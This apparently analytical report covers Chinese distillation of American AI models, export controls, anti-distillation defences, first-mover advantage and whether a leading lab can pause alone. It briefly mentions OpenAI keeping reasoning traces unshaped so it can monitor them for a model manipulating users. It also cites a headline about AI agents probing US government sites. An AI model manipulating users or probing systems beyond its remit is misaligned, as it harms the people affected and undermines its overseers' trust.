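Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-control term for goods or technology reaching unauthorized users. That wording doesn't make clear whether officials were also worried about foreign access more generally. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. It also promised the government access to future models before release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5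 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The episode is still relevant to distillation because it shows what users would lose under a complete block. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, argues that the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of these models, but only because they kept everyone from using them.

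### China's response

On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusation against Moonshot in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry called the American position a "double standard", said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened "all measures necessary" if the United States harmed China's interests. It named no American company. Even if its claim is true, distilling DeepSeek's R1 differs legally from what Moonshot is accused of, because DeepSeek permits it.

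China's threat to retaliate is credible. On June 8, the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later, China announced export control and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, which Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes as a likely response to the listing. In September, China again warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Uren says Washington left the Entity List alone to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

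### Whether enforcement can work

Uren expects enforcement to fail because distillation depends on a gray market that would exist even without distillation. Students, professors and programmers in China also want Claude, and resellers compete to supply them. Some resellers register accounts in bulk and provide foreign phone numbers for verification. When a provider requires identity checks, they forge documents or travel to poor countries to recruit people to complete them. Chinese customers can pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers exploit free credits and sell logs of their customers' conversations to model makers.

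Sanctions on known resellers may not help for long. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) points out that procurement networks keep shifting to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer and fewer of the firms involved.

Just Security argues for penalties that outweigh the benefits of distillation. Chinese firms currently gain a lot from distillation campaigns and risk little, so a credible threat of sanctions limiting their access to American technology and finance might change their behavior, even if some resellers survived. The sanctions would also burden American cloud companies by requiring them to screen their customers, and could create legal problems for American products built on Chinese open-weight models.

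The best evidence that higher costs slow followers comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by November 26. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new compute rule could push the release into 2027. This is a single anonymous account, and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

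Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each new model still trailed the frontier by the same amount on release day, a one-year interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

Resale makes stopping all distillation unrealistic, especially for narrow skills that a student model can learn from a thousand good examples. A campaign of 100 million exchanges is harder to hide and to replace, so making distillation harder could still reduce what followers gain. However, the reported delay at Z.ai came from the AI companies' own defenses, and Moonshot's warning concerns chips. The US government has yet to test whether sanctions for distillation would slow followers further.

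## Tests of defences: hidden reasoning, altered outputs and limits on access

AI companies can make distillation harder without waiting for courts or Congress. They can hide a model's reasoning, alter its output so that a model trained on it learns less, or restrict who may use it. Researchers have tested some of these defenses, mostly on small models. All of these defenses have drawbacks for honest customers.

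### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons for showing o1's users only summaries of the model's reasoning traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. OpenAI wanted to be able to check them, for example, for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it couldn't train the model to keep its traces within company policy. It also didn't want users to see traces that might break that policy.

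This explains why OpenAI would avoid training the traces, but not why it hid them from everyone. It could have shown them to researchers, or to customers who accepted a warning, without training them. Competition is a better reason to hide them from all customers, since any customer might be working for a rival. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean keeping other firms from training on the reasoning. As a developer, he was unhappy with the decision. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages and tried to make up for them by training o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

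### What customers see now

Anthropic was more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, but customers had to ask their account team for full traces from the Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting now returns the raw trace, and that recent models return a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI also provides summaries on request, though customers may have to verify their organization to get them from the latest models.

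| Model | Reasoning shown by default | Reasoning available on request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | None | Summary, possibly after verification |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | None | Summary |
| Gemini 3 models (Google) | None | Summary |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | Full trace, for anyone who runs the model | Not needed |
| R1 (DeepSeek, open-weight) | Full trace | Not needed |

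OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for the full reasoning trace, though customers see at most a summary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers should handle that model's raw traces, but notes that the models OpenAI runs itself don't provide them.

### Whether a student can learn without the trace

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how well hiding a model's reasoning works as a defence. They fine-tuned two small student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic. One teacher was R1, whose real traces were available for comparison. The other was GPT-5.4 mini, which provides only answers and summaries about a quarter as long as its traces. They also tried reconstructed traces, which another model wrote without seeing the originals.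 The table gives the students' scores on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| Training data | Qwen, R1 as teacher | Llama, R1 as teacher | Qwen, GPT-5.4 mini as teacher | Llama, GPT-5.4 mini as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 16.6% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 21.6% | 17.2% | 27.6% | 6.3% |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0% | 18.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
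| Reconstructed traces | 36.3% | 24.2% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| Full traces | 43.7% | 23.8% | Hidden | Hidden |

Answers and summaries were poor training data. Llama gained less than two points from training on R1's, and every other student model got worse. Hiding reasoning traces therefore defeats the simplest kind of copying, at least by small student models.

Reconstructed traces undid part of that protection. With R1 as the teacher, they raised Qwen's score by 8 points, compared with 15 for the real traces, and Llama did about equally well with either. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Qwen gained only 3 points and Llama almost nothing. A better reconstruction that drew on R1 raised Qwen to 43.7%, but training on R1's own traces gave the same score, so GPT-5.4 mini had added nothing on this test. On MATH500, Qwen scored about four points higher with the reconstruction than with R1's traces,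 while Llama scored seven points lower.

Increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 38.8% to 44.5%. Answers to 10,000 questions cost only $173. But the student models remained far below their teacher, GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 85.1%. In programming, Llama got worse even with R1's full traces, so that test can't show whether hiding the traces matters.

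In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could also recover hidden traces from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Altering what the student learns from

A company that wants to keep showing traces can try to make them less useful for training. Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling for this purpose in 2025. The method changes the scores that determine how likely the teacher is to choose each token:

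**Adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to a student**

A small stand-in student provides the estimate of harm, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Ideally, the teacher chooses tokens that were already plausible but make bad training data. As λ rises, the student learns less, but the teacher also makes more mistakes.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, measured this trade-off and proposed an alternative called a logit adapter. This small add-on changes the teacher's token scores (logits) but not the teacher itself. The researchers train it to favor tokens that are hard for a stand-in student to imitate, while staying close to the teacher's original choices. When these two aims conflict, training gives the first extra weight so that the second can't cancel it. In their experiments, the teacher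 was the 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the student was a 3B Llama model.

The table compares the two defences on GSM8K, a test of maths word problems. The last two columns show the results when the rival first discarded the 20% of traces that looked least natural.

| Teacher's accuracy | Student, sampling | Student, adapter | Student after filtering, sampling | Student after filtering, adapter |
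|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| About 84% | 55.7% | 50.8% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| About 79% | 50.4% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| About 65% | 38.6% | 34.2% | 41.3% | 44.6% |

Moving antidistillation sampling from its mildest to its strongest setting lowered the student's score by 22 points and the teacher's by 25. No company could sell a model with that trade-off. At the same teacher accuracy, the adapter lowers the student's score by a further 3 to 5.5 points, but strengthening it lowers the teacher's score about as much as strengthening the sampling does. Filtering removes the adapter's advantage at the two stronger settings.

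The adapter slows the teacher much less than antidistillation sampling does. With the adapter, the teacher took 22% longer to answer a batch of questions. With antidistillation sampling, it took three and a half times as long as the undefended teacher, partly because it wrote almost twice as many tokens. Hartman and colleagues found that, on average, about 59% of a trace produced by antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content. In their GSM8K tests, even the mildest of four settings reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, a much larger drop than Dao and colleagues found, so the damage depends heavily on the settings.

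Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer. Dao and colleagues had 100 traces checked without revealing which defence had produced them. The reasoning was fully valid in 36 of 50 traces from the adapter and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check included no undefended traces, so it can't show how many of the errors came from the defences.

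**Rewriting the finished trace.** Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher model finish its reasoning trace, then had a second language model rewrite it. To find effective rewriting instructions, they had a model propose many versions and scored each by how much it reduced the accuracy of stand-in student models. On reasoning benchmarks, the best method cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3% without reducing the teacher's accuracy, and often improved it.

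Stronger students lost more, possibly because they learned the corrupted patterns more thoroughly. If that also holds for very large students, rewriting would most hurt the followers that leaders worry about most. But it takes time and compute, because a second model has to process every trace, and it gives honest customers a deliberately less instructive account of the reasoning.

**Making the changes hard to notice.** A rival that can recognize altered reasoning traces can discard them or query the model again. Hartman and colleagues therefore delete whole sentences instead of distorting the text. Their method first removes sentences in which the model expresses doubt, then those in which it plans or checks its work. Within each group, it starts with the sentences that later steps draw on most. They tested it with teacher models of 7 and 12 billion parameters and student models of 1 to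 3 billion, mainly in mathematics. The students' accuracy fell further as the method removed more sentences.

Removing sentences from the traces doesn't change the final answers, so the teacher's accuracy on the MATH benchmark stayed at 54.7%, compared with 40.2% for antidistillation sampling at its strongest. But the traces became harder to read. An AI judge rated the originals 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.34 with up to five sentences removed. With up to 30 removed, it fell to 2.56, below the worst result for antidistillation sampling.

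The deletions were also noticeable on at least one measure. Hartman and colleagues measured how unpredictable the text was to another language model. Removing up to five sentences raised the unpredictability score of MATH traces by 24%, compared with at most 7% for antidistillation sampling. A more serious problem for honest users is that the method removes expressions of doubt first, so someone who reads the shortened trace may overestimate the model's confidence in its answer.

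**Why altered traces may not be enough.** All these methods protect traces that customers can see, but the companies behind the leading closed models already hide theirs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rival can ignore an altered trace and work from the answer alone. To stop that, a company would have to alter the answers too, as American security agencies have advised. A customer it wrongly suspected could then get bad answers without knowing it.

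Hartman and colleagues mention a method by Diao and colleagues that might avoid this drawback. It links the random choices used in answering similar questions from different accounts, so a rival with thousands of accounts should collect less varied data, while a single customer notices no difference.

### Watermarks and detection

A watermark can help to show where a student's training data came from, but it doesn't reduce the student's abilities. Ma and colleagues rewrite traces so that a student trained on them learns an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target phrase. If the company later prompts a suspected model with the trigger and it outputs the target, the model was probably trained on marked text.

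Ma and colleagues needed only a few questions to detect the watermark and had essentially no false alarms. Most earlier watermarks for this purpose rely on small statistical differences in word choice, which produce enough false alarms that an accused firm can deny the charge. Even a low error rate matters when a company checks many models, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent models will flag about two in every 200.

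Such a watermark could show that the text reached a rival's training data, which companies' logs usually don't show. It can't show who collected the text, because the rival might have bought transcripts or trained on another student model's output. It also doesn't measure how much the rival's model gained. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody knows whether watermarks survive when a rival trains on reconstructed traces.

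Detecting distillation while it happens is harder, because distillers are rare among customers. Suppose a company has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are distillers. A system that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers. The company can investigate further before closing accounts, but it can't do that for every request. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives error rates in its developer documentation.

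Some automatic safeguards already affect ordinary use. Anthropic says several recent Claude models may refuse a request that seems to ask for their internal reasoning in the answer. A developer who only wants a detailed explanation could also be refused. OpenAI discards a model's saved reasoning if a customer switches to a less capable model and, since GPT-6.2, also if the customer edits earlier parts of the conversation. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation, but an honest customer's agent may have to repeat work.

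### Limits on who gets access

OpenAI introduced identity checks for some advanced models in April 2025. A customer needs a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie or business documents. The company said it wanted to prevent unsafe use, but Business Standard (2025) suggested the checks might also serve to prevent intellectual property theft.

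The 90-day rule makes large campaigns more expensive. If each of the almost 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's alleged 45-day campaign had needed its own verified organization, the campaign would have required almost as many people with valid IDs. But a rival can send more requests through fewer accounts, and resellers already get past identity checks. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's verification a "baby step" that gives a false sense of security.

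Identity checks require honest customers to hand over personal documents. On the OpenAI developer forum, one customer objected to providing a government ID to get access to o3 and its reasoning summaries, and said the checks clearly hadn't slowed DeepSeek down.

Regional bans have the same weakness, as the volume of Alibaba's alleged traffic with Claude shows. They raise the price of access for rivals and give the model's developer a reason to close accounts, but they don't stop resellers.

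Companies can also release a model only to chosen customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations that pass one of its verification programs and, according to its *Migration guide*, limits Mythos 5.1 to approved customers in its Project Glasswing. Anthropic doesn't present these limits as protection against copying, and they would provide little, because Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, which the public can buy. To keep a capability from distillers, a company would have to withhold it from the public altogether, as some do for safety reasons.

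### What the defenses cost and how much time they buy

Hiding a model's reasoning affects far more people than the few who distill. A programmer can't see where the model went wrong, and a customer can't check the reasoning behind an answer. Summaries are a poor substitute, since Hartman and colleagues warn that they can introduce false statements and leave out important steps. OpenAI hid o1's traces partly so that it could monitor them, but outside safety researchers can't do the same without special access. They can study the traces of open-weight models, which may behave differently from the leading firms' best models.

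Giving vetted researchers access to full reasoning traces would reduce this drawback. Anthropic previously gave some customers full traces through their account teams, which suggests that such an arrangement is workable. A company would still have to trust each recipient, and a leak of even a thousand well-chosen traces could help a rival.

The speed with which DeepSeek followed o1 suggests that hidden traces don't protect a lead for long. Either DeepSeek got around OpenAI's defense, as OpenAI alleges, or it didn't need the traces. The experiment with GPT-5.4 mini supports this, because a rival that could learn from R1 gained little more from a closed model of similar ability. Hiding a leader's traces is therefore most useful until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken about four to eight months.

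Hiding reasoning probably matters more against the strongest followers. Moonshot, for example, can't learn frontier reasoning from another firm's open-weight model if its own is already the best. Z.ai's reported delay with GLM-5.5 suggests that several obstacles together can slow a follower. Nobody has yet tested these defences against a student model of that size, so a delay of some months is a plausible guess.

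## Market evidence on whether being first pays

A leader earns more from delaying followers by a few months only if customers pay more for its model during that time or stay with it afterward. Business researchers call the benefit of entering a market before rivals a first-mover advantage, and they have long studied it in other industries.

### What happened to pioneers in other industries

Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, reviewed the research and found three main sources of advantage for pioneers. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology, secure scarce assets before rivals do, and keep customers who would find it difficult or expensive to switch. But followers can use what the pioneer paid to develop, and they can wait until it is clear which products work. A change in technology may also help them enter the market, especially if the pioneer is slow to adapt.

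When Golder and Tellis (1993) published *Pioneer Advantage*, most surveys had found that pioneers had an advantage and put their average market share at about 30%. Golder and Tellis doubted the data because the surveys covered only surviving firms and relied on those firms' accounts of their own history. In one large database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used magazines and books written when each market was new to identify the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories.

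| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The earlier surveys had survivor bias because they covered only firms that lasted. The 10% average counts each failed pioneer's share as zero. Among the survivors alone, the average is 19%, so leaving out the failures almost doubles it. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to researchers misidentifying the pioneer. Some treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, for example, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years earlier.

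Early leaders are the firms that had the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after World War II. Their record doesn't show that waiting pays, because Golder and Tellis picked them for having already succeeded. The table leaves out other firms that entered just as late and failed. Market share also doesn't measure profit, and a pioneer that failed may have earned a good return first.

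Later studies looked at profits and the conditions that help pioneers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 2003 study in which being first lowered long-run profits on average. It also describes a study in which Europe's mobile phone pioneers lost their advantage when 3G networks replaced 2G. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers do worse where later entrants can use much better technology and where customers care more about quality than variety. Both conditions fit AI models well, so this research suggests that being first in AI will bring little advantage.

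### Five AI markets

Google built a capable chatbot before OpenAI did. It described the chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from the public, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of research by the app-data firm Sensor Tower.

ChatGPT's share of the market depends on what analysts count. Sensor Tower counts people, while Statcounter (2026) counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate based on sessions, where each use is counted separately.

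| What analysts count | Source | Date | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using apps and websites | Huang | March 2026 | Below 50% for the first time |
| Visits sent to other websites | Statcounter | April 2026 | 77%, down from 81% in October 2025 |
| Sessions at six chatbots | EconoTimes | September 2026 | Over 81% |

Part of the difference comes from heavier use. ChatGPT's users spend about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 100 for Gemini's and 120 for Claude's. But if ChatGPT had half of all users and each spent twice as long as a rival's user, it would account for two-thirds of all use, not four-fifths, so the sources must also differ in what they cover. All three sources still put ChatGPT far ahead more than two years after rivals matched GPT-4, which makes it the strongest example of the advantage of being first with a product.

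In programming, early entry mattered less. GitHub and OpenAI previewed Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021. The start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent meant to do whole programming jobs, in March 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code only in February 2025. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $1 billion that November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026), a page by the investor InterCapital. OpenAI then recovered some ground, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a focus on agents.

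OpenAI was clearly first with a reasoning model, but reasoning never became a separate market. Rivals added it to their chatbots within months. DeepSeek offered R1 in a free app, which topped Apple's American download chart a week after the model's release. A year later, DeepSeek's app, ChatGPT and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps. DeepSeek had gained a large audience, but it didn't charge users to chat.

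OpenAI twice led in video generation with Sora, but neither lead became a lasting business. The chips that made videos could also serve business customers, so Sora had to earn more per chip than OpenAI's other products, which a popular free app seldom does. Followers that stayed in the market had some sales. For example, Kuaishou reported revenue of more than 300 million yuan (about $42 million) from its video generator Kling for the third quarter of 2025.

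Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, opened in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Replika had offered an AI companion since 2017, but Character.AI's characters were far more capable, and its founders had led the work on LaMDA at Google. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. By February 2026, only 3% of American adults had ever used it, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), though the survey did not cover Character.AI's many teenage users. The company announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, about 3% of the 2023 valuation.

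Imitation probably wasn't the main cause of that failure. Google had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, and the lawsuits would have hurt the company even without a rival. The case better fits Montgomery and Lieberman's point about uncertainty, since later companion services could learn from Character.AI's legal trouble without going through it themselves.

### How fast the price of a capability falls

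List prices for reasoning models show how quickly a leader can lose its premium. A company that gave a model 1,000 problems, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, would pay for 2 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | $15 | $60 | $330 |
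| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.20 | $12 |
| OpenAI's o3 | June 2025 | $2 | $8 | $44 |

R1 cost 96% less than o1 after five weeks, but it wasn't quite as good. OpenAI's o3 was better than o1, so a customer who wanted at least o1's ability from OpenAI paid 87% less after six months, assuming both models use the same number of tokens. OpenAI had launched o3 in April at five times the June price and attributed the cut to more efficient software for running it, so competition isn't the only reason for the fall.

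Developers can charge a large premium for the newest model until rivals catch up. At its launch, o1 cost six times as much per output token as GPT-4o. In July 2026, many customers kept paying for Claude Fable 5, although GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good and cost less than half as much per task.

Paying more for the leader's model can make sense when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a task costs $2 with a follower's model and $5 with the leader's, and each failure takes an employee an hour to fix, at $100. If the follower's model fails on 20% of tasks and the leader's on 10%, the average total cost per task is $22 with the follower's model and $15 with the leader's. For a casual question, where a mistake costs almost nothing, the follower's model is the better choice because it is cheaper.

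### What leaders and followers earn

Both leading companies grew very fast in 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its filing to go public, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's figures come from a person familiar with them, and the two earlier ones in the table are calculated from growth rates reported in The Straits Times.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
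|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |

Anthropic was a latecomer to chatbots, but its revenue rose from 40% of OpenAI's to 170% in a year. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's position. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports some sales gross, before partners take their share, which makes its revenue look larger than that of firms reporting net.

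When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios warned that it put pressure on the American laboratories' pricing power and enormous valuations. The pressure on prices had only a small effect in the next quarter. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million compared with the quarter before, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage must have added about $6 billion.

Revenue growth alone does not show that being first pays. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s assessment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes,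 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has since gone two months without growing, and that its results were almost 20% below its own projections.

Followers earn far less than leaders. MiniMax and Zhipu published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from consumer apps, and Zhipu had 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half. Together, these sums are less than 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Both firms' losses were several times their revenue. These figures predate the strongest Chinese models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

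Chinese models look much more impressive by usage than by these revenues. Several are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many firms' models, but Epoch AI points out that most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. Usage of an open-weight model also may not bring its developer any income, since any cloud company can run the model and keep the customer's payment.

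The best open-weight models are not always very cheap either. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight frontier model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest, cost about 90% less. A follower close to the frontier needs a lot of compute for each answer, as the leader does, which limits how far it can undercut the leader's price.

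### Why customers kept paying the leaders

Quality probably explains much of Anthropic's growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes the growth to business demand for Claude's programming skills. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. Customers of that size have the means and the incentive to test several models on their own work.

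Businesses seem to want a model near the frontier from a supplier they already use. If they wanted only the best model, revenue should move between firms whenever the lead changes, which has happened every few weeks. Yet in the quarter when GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1, both companies grew by almost 50%. Contracts, security reviews and software written around one company's model make switching slower, though there are no public figures on how much.

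Consumers can switch more easily. In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, people uninstalled ChatGPT at up to three times the usual rate. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. Neither model had suddenly improved, so these users switched because of trust. ChatGPT regained the lead in downloads on March 6 and has kept it, which suggests that habit and name recognition still strongly influence which model consumers choose.

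Distribution also matters in the consumer market. In Pew's survey, 17% of American adults had used Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, compared with 6% for Claude, although Claude's models were stronger. Microsoft and Meta can offer an assistant to people who already use Windows or WhatsApp, and Google does the same with Gemini on Android phones. But having more users doesn't guarantee more income. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026) cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% ChatGPT, yet Anthropic earned more than OpenAI.

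A shortage of compute also protects leaders. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, though such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. A company does that when it has more demand than its chips can serve. A rival with an equal model can't take many customers if it also lacks the chips to serve them, so prices fall less than they otherwise would.

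Early revenue helps a leader reserve future capacity, the kind of scarce asset Montgomery and Lieberman had in mind. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so these commitments could ruin the company if followers took its customers or demand fell.

Quality near the frontier and enough compute look like the best explanations in the business market, while habit and distribution seem to matter more among consumers. In both markets, a firm gains more from staying near the front than from reaching any single capability first, so the extra margin in the lead-time formula doesn't drop to zero as soon as a rival catches up.

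Comparing cases can't show how large that margin is. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, and in a market growing that fast, both leaders and followers can make money. Strong firms are also more likely both to be first and to succeed, so their success may owe little to timing. Deciding who was first can also be arbitrary. Lieberman once abandoned a study of internet companies partly because he couldn't decide how to classify a firm that entered two days after another.

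The government's June 2026 order came close to an experiment, because it kept Claude Fable 5 offline while Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. Weekly sales from that period would show how many customers moved to a rival, how many switched to an older Claude, and how many came back, but Anthropic has published only quarterly totals.

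## What fast following means for a leader that holds back

A leader can use its head start to make money or to work more carefully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Unilateral restraint is when one company delays, limits or stops its work without a matching promise from its rivals. How much this achieves depends on how soon the rivals catch up and how much the leader's work speeds them up.

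### The argument against pausing alone

1. The leader's closest rivals are only weeks or months behind.
2. If the leader stops for longer than that, a rival reaches the same capability and then moves ahead.
3. The pause therefore delays the next dangerous capability by no more than the length of the lead.
4. The company that paused loses revenue, staff and influence, and the new leader may be less careful.
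5. A company that worries about safety does more good by staying in front.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts much of this. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. President Trump also cited the race with China when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

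Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated, and he asks how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination. If it wouldn't, the fourth step is weaker than it looks.

The main objection is to the second step, which assumes that followers keep their pace after the leader stops. Followers that train on the leader's answers, borrow its methods and choose projects based on what worked for it should slow down too. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can pull others toward better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that a company can set a good example from second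 place.

### How long a pause can last

A simple mathematical model shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let the lead be L months, and let d be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. In a normal month both firms make one month's worth of progress, so the lead stays the same. In each month of a pause, the leader makes no progress, while the follower still makes 1 − d months' worth.

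**Months until the follower catches up = L / (1 − d)**

| Lead | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |

A leader loses 1 − d months of its lead for each month it pauses. A leader that starts four months ahead and pauses for six months would end up two months behind if d is 0, one month ahead if d is 0.5, and two and a half months ahead if d is 0.75.

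Slowing down causes the same total delay as stopping, spread over a longer time. With a four-month lead and d at 0.5, a leader working at half speed keeps its lead for 16 months, compared with 8 if it stops. In both cases, by the time the lead is gone, the leader has made 8 months less progress than it would have at full speed.

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A leader six months ahead could gain that much time without losing its place only if d were between 0.5 and 0.75.

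### How much followers depend on the leader

Among the top American firms, d is probably close to zero over short periods. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.1 in eight days, with a model it must have started training long before. Even if d were 0.5, a one-month lead would allow a pause of only two months.

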